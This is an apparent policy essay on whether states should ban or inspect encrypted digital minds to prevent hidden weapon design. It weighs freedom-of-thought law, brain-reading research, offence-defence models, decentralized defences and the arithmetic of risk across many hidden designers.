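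Suppose a state lets inspectors examine any actor, whether made of neurons, software or both, that can do more than a set number of specialist-years of unobserved design work in a year. A specialist-year is the work one competent specialist does in a year. The state applies this rule to a gifted human team, one human-speed digital person and a thousand fast copies. The numbers are only illustrative. The small design in the table takes five specialist-years, the effort Bostrom assigns to his "moderately easy" weapons, on the generous assumption that all of that effort is design. The large design takes ten thousand.

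| Actor | Specialist-years of design per year | Time for the small design | Time for the large design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five gifted humans, each as productive as four ordinary specialists | 20 | 3 months | 500 years |
| One digital person at human speed | 1 | 5 years | 10,000 years |
| A thousand copies, each 100 times faster than a human | 100,000 | 26 minutes | 5 weeks |

With the threshold at 100, inspectors would examine only the thousand copies. They would leave the single digital person alone, encrypted or not. That seems right, since the human team can do twenty times more than that person can, and nobody proposes inspecting the team members' minds. With the threshold at 10, inspectors would also examine the human team. With the threshold below 1, they would examine every competent specialist in the world.

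Whether any threshold would help depends on how hard the weapon is to design. If the design takes five specialist-years, the gifted humans finish in three months while staying well under a threshold of 100, and the digital person finishes in five years. A threshold low enough to stop them would also cover nearly every trained biologist, so the reductio applies in full to easy designs. If the design takes ten thousand specialist-years, no small human team could finish it in a lifetime, and a team large enough to finish it would be hard to hide. A thousand fast copies would need five weeks. For a weapon that hard to design, the supporter has found a real difference between hidden digital minds and hidden human thought, but it holds only for large populations of fast digital minds.

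The table overstates the copies' ability, because a thousand copies of one person share that person's blind spots, some problems have to be solved one step at a time, and encryption slows everything down. The rule would also have to count the ability of whatever an actor controls. A human team that rents software able to do the work of a thousand fast designers has that ability too.

Applying the same threshold to humans and digital people could still treat them unequally, depending on how each is inspected. Inspectors examine a human team by reading its notebooks, visiting its laboratory and checking what it has bought. If they examined the copies by reading their minds, they would be doing something they never do to humans. A limit on computing would avoid this, because it could be enforced without reading anyone's thoughts. The operator of an encrypted computation can see how large it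 is, so a state could grant each encrypted person enough computing power for a life at human speed, including the computers inside the virtual home, and require them to do anything beyond that in readable form. The limit could still fail if somebody found a much more efficient way to run a mind, or if copies spread themselves over many operators who each believed they were hosting one person.

### Brains that nobody can read yet

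A supporter might answer more simply that states do not read human brains because they can't. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the authorities could read a digital mind if it were unencrypted.

Scientists have made modest progress in reading brains. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) describes an experiment in which volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers and held the intention for a few seconds. Researchers could tell from their brain activity which they intended with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In another study, researchers could tell from brain scans which virtual houses people had toured earlier. In 2005, a research group with links to a company that sells brain-based lie detection claimed about 90 per cent reliability.

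According to an undated talk recorded by the University of Oxford, early enthusiasm for such results faded. Later researchers struggled to replicate many of the studies, and the neuroscientist Martha Farah argued that scans can show correlations across a group without being accurate enough to identify one person's mental state. Interest revived when researchers trained artificial neural networks to reconstruct what people were watching from their brain activity. The images were too vague to identify an individual, but clear enough to distinguish a person from an animal. Implanted devices have since turned neural signals into speech or text for people who cannot speak.

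All these methods recover something the researchers knew to look for, usually from a willing subject. Finding an original weapon design in the head of somebody who is hiding it is much harder. Still, a difference based only on present technical limits will shrink as the technology improves. Supporters who would make reliable brain reading compulsory accept that their argument forbids private thought once the technology allows it. Those who would not must have some reason for protecting human thought that does not depend on feasibility, and that reason may well protect digital people too.

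Supporters of the argument would also struggle to justify waiting for brain readers to be invented. If, as Bostrom argues, states may need to build surveillance before they know which danger it will have to stop, they should already be trying to develop brain readers.

Banning encryption would also not be enough to expose what a simulated brain is thinking. The Oxford speaker borrows from the philosophy of mind a distinction between the vehicle of a mental state, such as a pattern of neural activity, and its content, which is what the person is thinking. An overseer who can read every bit of an unencrypted brain simulation has a perfect record of the vehicles, but needs a theory that connects patterns to contents to find a weapon design among them. Anyone with such a theory could apply it to living brains too, and only the limits of brain scanners would still protect human thoughts. So a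 ban would begin to reveal the thoughts of human-like digital people at about the time scientists had solved half the problem of reading everyone else's.

Files are easier to read than thoughts, so the ban would be useful for inspecting files first. An overseer who understood nothing about a digital person's brain could still open the documents and simulations in their virtual home. Supporters of the ban then have to say whether the state needs to see the person's mind or their files.

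### Watching conduct and reading thought

The cameras in Bostrom's system record what people do, so they cannot record what a human being merely imagines, such as a pathogen. Bostrom can therefore, without contradicting himself, accept the table's conclusions about notebooks, rooms and whispers but reject the one about brains, which would extend surveillance from what people do to what they think.

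The distinction between thought and conduct is the best defence of his position, but it does little to help a supporter of the ban. If states may police only conduct, they may no more inspect an encrypted person's thoughts than a human being's. The distinction also weakens the premise that police must be able to see the decisive preparation, because thinking would be the one kind of preparation they may not inspect.

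American secrecy law already works roughly this way. Nuclear weapon designs are classified no matter who produces them, so a physicist's private deduction could in principle be a state secret as soon as she makes it. But the government intervenes when the information is about to spread. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy took legal action when the magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish an article by Howard Morland on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb.

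For a human being, the skull is a rough boundary between thought and conduct, though people disagree about which side notebooks fall on. In *Freedom of thought*, his report as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed (2021) describes the view that diaries, search histories and the contents of a smartphone can be part of a person's thinking rather than records of it. Some people with dementia, for example, use their phones as a substitute for memory. He notes that protecting such things absolutely would cause complications, including in the justice system, and that they already have qualified protection under the right to privacy.

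For a digital person in a secure home, the mind, the notebook and the laboratory simulator are all data inside one encrypted program. A designer could perhaps separate them, sealing the mind while letting inspectors watch the simulator. The occupant would then be in much the same position as a human with a camera in the study. But a digital person might be able to enlarge their own memory and reasoning until they no longer needed the simulator, and inspectors would then have nothing to watch. If a thousand copies of one person discuss a problem inside the same home, it is also unclear whether they are having a conversation, which the police are sometimes allowed to monitor, or whether this is one person thinking.

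### Freedom of thought in law

Human rights law draws its main line between inner thought and outward acts. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The standard interpretation of the article is *General comment No. 22* (1993) by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty. According to the Committee, Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, governments may not suspend it even in a public emergency, and nobody can compel a person to reveal their thoughts. The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) gives the same unconditional protection to holding opinions, and treats any law that makes an opinion a crime as incompatible with the Covenant.

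Governments may restrict the outward expression of a religion or belief, but only by law and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee reads this list strictly and points out that national security is not on it. The European Convention on Human Rights also makes the inner side of freedom of thought absolute while sometimes allowing states to interfere with its outward side, according to *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, a paper on whether courts could order brain scans without consent. A thought put into speech falls under the separate right to free expression, which states may also limit.

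The law gives unconditional protection to only one of the four cases in the reductio, the brain. A state that respects the Covenant could search notebooks and bug rooms under strict conditions, but it could not order general brain reading, however grave the emergency. Anyone who accepts the argument for the ban and applies it consistently to humans has to reject this part of human rights law.

The law also has a moral rationale. When governments drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s, the French delegate René Cassin called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". The US Supreme Court justice Benjamin Cardozo, quoted in *On Neurorights*, had described it in 1937 as the "matrix" of nearly every other freedom. Shaheed reports that the drafters of the Declaration had in mind the persecution of scientists as well as dissidents and free thinkers, so the right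 covers scientific ideas. People also need to be able to consider ideas they will later reject. Bostrom worries that people who believe everything they say and do is on the record might become guarded and blandly conventional. If the record included their thoughts, they might lose the ability to consider an unpopular idea at all.

These reasons apply to anyone who thinks. The Covenant was written for human beings, and whether its protections would extend to a digital person is an open question. But if a woman uploaded herself and kept the same beliefs and doubts, it would be strange for her to lose a right she had held all her life because her thoughts now ran on a different kind of machine.

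The right is strong, but its scope is largely unsettled. International law does not define "thought". Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, never decided a complaint on the basis of freedom of thought, and that the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question. More than 100 national constitutions recognize the freedom, but they formulate it differently. The American Convention on Human Rights combines it with freedom of expression and does not appear to make it absolute. Scholars disagree about whether emotions and unconscious processes count. In late 2025, *Enslaving Minds* still described one of its central principles, that nobody may impermissibly alter another person's thoughts, as largely uncertain in meaning.

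That uncertainty is one reason some scholars want new rights for the mind, or "neurorights". Ienca and Andorno propose four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Opponents answer that courts can protect people by interpreting existing rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, in light of new technology. Chile began amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and legislators in Colorado and California later took up neural data. In 2025 there was still no agreement on whether to create new rights or reinterpret existing ones.

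The wording of such protections would matter a great deal to digital people. The talk recorded by the University of Oxford distinguishes neural privacy, which covers measurements of the brain, from mental privacy, which covers information about a person's thoughts and feelings from any source. A digital person has no neurons to measure, so a law that protected only neural data would not protect them, but a right to mental privacy could cover the running state of their mind.

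### Whether an absolute right can give way to catastrophe

Ienca and Andorno ask whether mental privacy should be absolute or whether the state could sometimes override it, as it can most privacy rights. They cite the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe's view that the skull should be a domain of absolute privacy. The Covenant clearly forbids the state to override freedom of thought, but a moral philosopher can still ask whether this is right when the alternative is more than a billion deaths.

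One view is that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so governments must look for other protection and accept the remaining risk. Another is that rights outweigh ordinary gains in welfare but give way when the harm becomes extreme enough. Lawyers may also be tempted to keep the right absolute but define thought narrowly enough to exclude plans to kill. That would preserve the wording of the law but remove most of its value, because someone would have to read every thought to find out which ones it protected.

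Even if rights do give way to extreme harm, a supporter of the ban still has to justify reading people who are not suspected of anything. People who defend an exception to the equally absolute prohibition on torture usually imagine a prisoner who is known to have planted a bomb, with no other way to stop the attack. Under the ban, the state would read millions of innocent people to find out whether there is a suspect among them. An exception for known emergencies would allow, at most, the forced reading of a particular mind on strong evidence. A supporter can fairly reply that even this would be impossible if the mind is encrypted and nobody else holds the key, so the ban must come first. But a rule that strips protection from everybody, in case one of them later becomes a suspect, is a standing practice and needs a much stronger justification than an exception does.

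### Inventions that nobody has thought of

A critic can also object that the argument for the ban relies on a weapon nobody has invented, which might be easy to make once somebody has the idea. We could say the same of anything. Before anyone had studied the matter, for all anybody knew, glass and a battery could destroy a city, and a government that acted on mere possibility would have confiscated all glass. If an unknown invention justifies banning encrypted minds, it could also justify banning chemistry lessons, private conversation or time alone to think.

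Mere possibility also supports opposite conclusions. An encrypted mind might design the vaccine that stops a pandemic, and a worldwide inspection system might have a flaw that leads to a catastrophe. Unless supporters of a ban can show that one possibility is more likely than the others, the possibilities cancel out.

Bostrom ties the strength of his argument to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, not to its mere possibility. To extend this reasoning to encrypted minds, a supporter of a ban would need at least four probabilities: that a weapon of the right kind becomes possible in a given period, that an encrypted mind designs it before anybody else does, that no earlier sign gives the plot away, and that a ban would have prevented it. Suppose they are 10, 10, 50 and 50 per cent. The ban then removes a 0.25 per cent chance of devastation, or 3 million expected deaths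 if devastation means 1.2 billion deaths. With 1, 1, 10 and 10 per cent, it removes a one-in-a-million chance, or 1,200 expected deaths. The results differ by a factor of 2,500, and neither set of numbers rests on evidence, though both might seem reasonable to somebody.

The size of the imagined catastrophe matters as much as its probability. Bostrom sets his threshold well below human extinction, which helps him against the critic. When the stakes are large but limited, a tiny probability gives a small expected loss, which ordinary interests can outweigh. Someone who counted everyone who might ever live could multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number and derive a reason for any measure.

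Slowing down invention also does harm. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is steadily losing value, for instance because people die of ageing that better technology might prevent. He raises it to compare the dangers of technology with those of nature, but it also suggests that a ban on encrypted minds would lead to deaths every year it lasted, if those minds would do useful research or if a fear of being read would make researchers more timid.

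The objection is strongest against Bostrom's claim that governments should build surveillance before they know what it is for. The UN Human Rights Committee requires restrictions even on outward religious practice to be proportionate to a specific need, and an invention nobody has thought of does not establish one. Bostrom's reply, that a warning might come only hours or days before the attack, is a serious one. It justifies acting on a general estimate of the danger, but the measure must still be proportionate to that estimate.

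Hidden thinking is connected to the danger in a way that long walks and window glass are not, because weapons need designers and encryption hides design. That is reason enough to worry about encrypted minds, and perhaps to limit hidden computing power, which would do little harm to most digital people. A ban on every encrypted mind, including those that think no faster than we do, would remove a protection against kidnapping and torture, so justifying it would require a much higher probability of catastrophe.

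## The objection that attack is not so much stronger than defence

Suppose an encrypted mind designs a terrible weapon, and nobody finds out until an accomplice uses it. Civilization would still have hospitals, laboratories, air filters and quarantines, and the case for a ban assumes that all of these would fail. This is an assumption of offence dominance, a condition in which causing a given harm takes far fewer resources than preventing or surviving it. Critics think the assumption is extreme and that nobody has shown it to be true. They can draw on work about pathogens, software, armies and AI policy, so applying its arguments to encrypted minds is a reconstruction.

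### The Friendly World Hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's claim the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if it never leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life. He now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously and complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the Friendly World Hypothesis as obvious without arguing for it.

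The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and Nielsen describes a continuum of positions between them. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, while Nielsen's definition concerns the extinction of civilization. A technology that made two billion deaths nearly certain could therefore confirm Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting Nielsen's. So even if the world is friendly in Nielsen's sense, a critic of the ban still has to show that a hidden designer would probably fail to cause the smaller catastrophe.

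In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) explains that the world would be unfriendly if it contained "recipes for ruin". These are simple, inexpensive instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology settled whether such recipes exist. He now thinks it also depends on the state of the world. A pathogen that would kill much of one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective shield against them.

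Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fires don't occur there, so the inhabitants have no reason to fear them. Once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, which on Earth will light a stove, anybody could start a fire that burns the sand and spreads across the surface. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

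This helps a critic of the ban. If the state of the world partly determines which recipes are ruinous, a society can prevent a recipe from doing such damage by changing the world, without reading anybody's mind to find out who has it. A population that breathes filtered air may suffer only an ordinary outbreak from a pathogen that would have devastated earlier generations.

But Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against in any environment. One example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about "grey goo", something tiny that copies itself using the material around it, and he thinks the only protection might be to stop people from developing it. He expects that somebody will eventually discover recipes for ruin if science continues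 under its present institutions. He therefore doubts the Friendly World Hypothesis, which he named himself.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides spend more, though people often describe it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the half-wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both countries had spent twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done notably better.

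They make the idea precise with a model of software. A "zero day" is a flaw that the developers and users of a program don't know about. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that the attacker and the defender search for them independently and at random, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D, and neither spends more than N, the expected number of zero days is

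A × (N − D) / N.

For a program with ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Effort spent by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero days | Effort an attacker would need to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | No amount is enough |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mainly helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of ground invasions. The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and real searches are not perfectly independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe find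 that the basic mechanism survives reasonable adjustments for correlated discoveries and diminishing returns.

The assumption of equal spending favours a hidden designer. If only one mind in a million wants to destroy civilization, the rest could easily devote more effort to defence than that mind devotes to attack. In the model, if a defender spends nine units and an attacker spends one, the attacker is left with 0.1 zero days on average. But the rest might not spend that much.

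Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A fully prepared defender can stop an attack at any single point. A defender who invests enough can be fully prepared at every point. If the defender invests less, the attacker can exploit a gap somewhere. And the attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at even one point, and otherwise fails.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If each interceptor destroys its target 90 per cent of the time, every missile that gets through hits, and the two sides launch equal numbers, then ten missiles produce one hit on average and a thousand produce a hundred. When both sides spend more, only the attacker benefits, unless the defender can launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt.

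They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so nobody can cite them to show that more biotechnology will eventually favour defence. But their conditions do suggest what to look for. If defenders have to prepare a separate vaccine or other defence for every possible pathogen, they will never finish. But pathogens spread between people in only a few ways, and a society that made air, water and surfaces safe could cover most of them, whatever the pathogen. The critic's hope therefore rests mainly on general defences that work against weapons nobody has identified.

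### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a programme for building such defences in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The abbreviation stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The programme builds on differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which Bostrom also supports. Buterin adds the condition that the defences must not give more power to a central authority, because he thinks such an authority is often itself the source of the risk. He cites Bostrom's freedom tags as an example of what to avoid.

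Buterin thinks the two parts of his programme support each other. Where defence is easy, people can safely have democratic and decentralized politics, but where it is hard, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. He also criticizes people who want to decentralize technology without caring whether it favours defence, since that leaves a permanent danger that somebody will cause a catastrophe or seize power by promising protection from one. The same criticism applies to a critic of the ban who cares only about the privacy of digital people and has no plan for defence.

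Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Non-proliferation policies limit who can obtain a powerful system, for example by licensing developers or restricting the release of models. Resilience policies improve society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the system. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because limits on access are hard to enforce as the technology becomes cheaper and more widely known, and because concentrating control in a few hands creates single points of failure. They think much of the protection belongs where the harm would occur. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud.

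A ban on encrypted minds is a kind of non-proliferation, since it tries to keep the ability to design weapons away from anyone the authorities cannot watch. Like other non-proliferation measures, it fails if a single machine goes undetected. Resilience would still protect people if the ban failed or if a human designed the weapon. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, so anyone who expects weapons like those in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario to arrive suddenly has less reason to rely on their argument.

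Somebody also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, and markets supply too little of it because people who don't pay benefit as much as those who do. He thinks both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved, and he suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. Buterin later proposed making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Laboratories and computer operators would then have a financial reason to secure their systems before an attack.

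### Clean air, vaccines and patches

In *d/acc*, Buterin describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists identify the genetic sequence of a new virus, and by the next day an update lets pocket air testers recognize it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people take no special precautions, because buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60 per cent wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. The outbreak, which might have been five times worse than Covid-19, disappears after two months.

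This is a story, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each would infect five others without protection. If filtered air halves transmission, testing and isolation halve it again, and masks remove 40 per cent of the rest, the number falls to 0.75. Together, the three measures stop an epidemic that would still grow exponentially with any one of them alone. Filtered air and masks would work against a pathogen nobody had seen before, and so would testing and isolation once the testers had its sequence.

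A supporter of the ban could reply with the same calculation. If each infected person would otherwise infect fifteen others, the three measures reduce the number only to 2.25, and the epidemic continues to grow. Filtering air also does little against a disease that spreads through water. The three measures are enough only if the pathogen's transmissibility is below a certain level, and a designer could aim for a higher one.

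The record of real vaccines is more encouraging on design than on timing. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines tested in large trials that December. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but more than a million people died in the meantime. A weapon that killed quickly could do most of its damage within such a delay, so Buterin's case depends heavily on his "weeks". In his 2025 review he reported progress on open-source vaccines whose safety and effectiveness outsiders can verify, and wider recognition that indoor air quality matters. This suggests that people are working on the defences, but we still don't know how many deaths the defences would prevent in a deliberate attack.

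Nielsen gives a reason for caution about relying on vaccines. Scientists once accidentally made mousepox, a mouse virus, far more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. This raised concern that someone could do something similar with smallpox. Though the result is in mice, it suggests that a vaccine against the natural form of a disease may not protect people from a designed one.

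Defenders have a better chance of saturation in software, where they can use the same search tools as attackers. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed. The tools have improved greatly since, which in the model counts as a rise in effort on both sides. Whether that helps defenders depends on how close they are to finding most of the flaws, and on whether they find them faster than programmers introduce new ones.

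Automation may give defenders an advantage at any level of effort, because attackers and defenders who use similar tools are likely to find the same flaws, and defenders can repair any flaw that both sides find. In the extreme case, where two equally diligent sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, and the most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported him without settling the matter. If he is right, repairing flaws does little to reduce the number available to attackers until defenders have found a large share of them. Even then, a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it.

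### Where defence may fall short

Bostrom accepts that better defences can close a vulnerability. In his easy-nukes story, the danger would end once people could affordably stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. But he suspects that such protection may be impossible against nuclear weapons, in which case the world would remain permanently vulnerable. He also warns that destruction might keep its advantage even when technology has matured. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models do not rule this out for a weapon that does not meet their conditions.

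Even where a defence is possible, it may arrive late. If a new weapon creates a 1 per cent chance of devastation every month until the defence is ready, a two-year gap gives about a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a one-year gap about 11 per cent. Accelerating the defence by a year would be very valuable, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptable. This is the strongest reply to the constructive version of the objection, because Buterin and his allies can promise to shorten the gap but not to have the defence ready before the weapon appears.

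Buterin takes a version of this reply seriously. He says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave too little time to build everything he wants. In that case he would start with legal liability. If that were not enough, he would favour giving the world the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. The approval would cover all devices or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only an enemy's hardware. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

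Pausing all large-scale computing hardware would stop many encrypted minds without reading any, as would an order to pause encrypted minds at the first alarm. But it would also stop everyone else using that hardware, including the researchers designing a cure. It would miss an encrypted mind that could run on a laptop, so it would help when the danger comes from thinking on a large scale but do little about a single designer who needs only a small computer.

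Humanity's survival of its inventions so far, which critics often cite, is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of devastation had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, our chance of getting through eighty years would have been about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been about 92 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although it counts heavily against a risk of 5 per cent a year. The record also covers only technologies we have already invented, while Bostrom worries about the next one. He mentions one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

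A similar argument is that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened naturally. Nielsen discusses this using the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes any ordinary water it touches. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would explore only a minute fraction of them, but a designer who understands water would not search at random. The same is true of pathogens, so the fact that evolution has not produced a particular disease is only weak evidence that a skilled designer could not.

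Defenders may also have to protect every target, while an attacker needs to find only one gap. The expected number of zero days does not show how much this matters. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, if each side finds exactly five, the attacker has a 99.6 per cent chance of holding at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance is still about 98 per cent if each finds eight and 90 per cent if each finds nine, and it falls to zero only when the defender finds all ten. If one gap were enough to end civilization, nearly all of the benefit of defence would come from closing the last gap.

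This reply is less damaging if defences come in layers. An attacker who gets past the filters in one building may still meet testing, isolation and vaccines, and partial success at each layer reduces the number of deaths. An attack that kills a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history but fall well short of the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom's definition requires. Imperfect defence helps a great deal against weapons whose harm grows with the number of failures, but little against a weapon that destroys everything once it gets through anywhere. The argument for the ban is strongest for weapons of the second kind.

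### Secrecy on both sides

Nobody can prepare a specific defence against a design they have never seen. Bostrom mentions that people might argue against secrecy in the easy-nukes story because openness lets more people work on countermeasures. When a university laboratory discovers a dangerous technique, other scientists can study it and begin work on a treatment, but if an encrypted mind discovers it, they can't start until somebody uses it. A hidden designer can also choose a weapon that existing defences do not cover, since the defenders' work is often public.

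Secrecy gives the designer less of an advantage once the weapon is released. Laboratories can sequence a pathogen from its victims, so the length of the designer's head start depends on how fast defenders can respond. Secrecy doesn't weaken filters and other general defences, because they work without knowledge of the design. A society that relied on them could tolerate more private thought than one that depended on a vaccine for each disease.

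Defenders also benefit from private computation. Buterin observes that much of biotechnology depends on sharing information, which people will often do only if they are confident that others will use it for a single purpose. He names fully homomorphic encryption and obfuscation among the technologies that could give them that confidence. For instance, hospitals in different countries could search their combined records for the first signs of an outbreak without revealing any patient's file. The air testers in his 2042 story rely on similar techniques.

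Private computation could also help defenders handle dangerous knowledge. To anticipate a weapon, a defender has to think about how it would work, and a leak of that thinking might help an attacker. An encrypted mind could study the threat and release a treatment without ever revealing the weapon. But an overseer could not check that it had done only that.

This consideration counts against some bans more than others. A government that banned only encrypted minds could still let hospitals compute on encrypted records. But a consistent ban would cover every computation that could design a weapon and can't be monitored. Such a ban could include many of the tools that defenders want, unless regulators could reliably tell a search of medical records from a search for a pathogen without seeing either.

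### What would change people's minds

No single experiment can settle the matter, because both hypotheses are about every technology people might ever develop and the order in which they develop them. Nielsen points out that inventing a cheap technology that could destroy us would count against the Friendly World Hypothesis, but would not show that such a discovery had been nearly inevitable. Evidence can still make one hypothesis or the other more plausible.

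A supporter of the ban should become less confident if general defences begin to work against threats that their builders did not anticipate. Good evidence would be a trial in which whole towns filtered their indoor air and then had far fewer outbreaks of several unrelated diseases, or a new epidemic in which people received an effective vaccine weeks after scientists sequenced the pathogen. In software, the evidence would be increasingly powerful tools finding fewer and fewer serious flaws in well-maintained programs, as the model predicts when defenders approach saturation. Secrecy would also give a hidden designer much less advantage if independent teams of defenders regularly found whatever a secret team had found.

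A critic should become more worried if scientists identified a threat that no known defence could meet even in principle, or if each improvement in defensive tools consistently came years after the attack it was meant to stop. A critic should also worry if defenders kept finding serious flaws at the same rate however hard they searched, since that would mean they were still at the stage where extra effort helps the attacker. The most direct evidence would come from exercises in which a trusted team, working in isolation, tried to design harmless stand-ins for a weapon while defenders who knew nothing about them tried to prepare. If the defenders contained nearly all of the stand-ins, the case for reading everyone's thoughts would be much weaker. If they usually failed, critics could no longer rely on resilience alone.

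## How many hidden designers it takes

Defences that stop nearly every attack may still fail if there are enough attackers, so a supporter of the ban can argue that in a large population of encrypted minds, one is bound to get through. Bostrom notes in a footnote that if many actors each have some independent probability of taking an action, the probability that at least one takes it tends to one as their number grows. The application to encrypted minds is this report's reconstruction. Nobody knows how many such minds there will be or how likely any of them is to cause a catastrophe, so the numbers in the calculations are illustrative.

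### One success among many

Call the number of encrypted minds N, and let p be the probability that any one of them designs a civilization-ending weapon and somebody then uses it. Because p covers everything that has to happen, from the motive to the obstacles between a finished design and an attack, it may be very small. Each mind fails with probability 1 − p. If the minds act independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

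1 − (1 − p)^N.

With an illustrative p of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Encrypted minds | Expected successes (N × p) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

The chance of catastrophe reaches one half when N is about 0.69/p (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If p were one in a billion, that would take about 693 million minds.

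The risk depends on the expected number of successes. When that number is far below one, the risk is almost equal to it, so halving the number of minds roughly halves the risk. When it is well above one, halving the number of minds barely lowers the risk. Going from ten expected successes to five, for example, lowers it from 99.995 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Two people who agree on every other premise can therefore disagree sharply about the value of a partial remedy if one expects 0.1 successes and the other expects 10.

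The successful designer need not be malicious. Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse" affects people who share goals but judge the evidence differently. If enough of them can act alone, one will probably make even a very unwise decision, such as publishing the design of a nuclear weapon. An encrypted mind might release a pathogen's details because it wrongly believed that openness would speed up the search for a cure. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagined millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. "One person's act of irrationality, or even one person's error" could then kill everybody.

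### Risk that builds up over the years

If each mind has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk grows with the number of minds and the years they live. A trillion minds living for a century have 100 trillion mind-years between them. To keep the chance of catastrophe over that century below 1 per cent, the expected number of catastrophes must stay below about 0.01, so p must be below 10^-16 per mind per year. At that rate, a single mind would take, on average, hundreds of thousands of times the present age of the universe to cause a catastrophe. For eight billion minds the limit is about 1.3 × 10^-14, which is 125 times higher.

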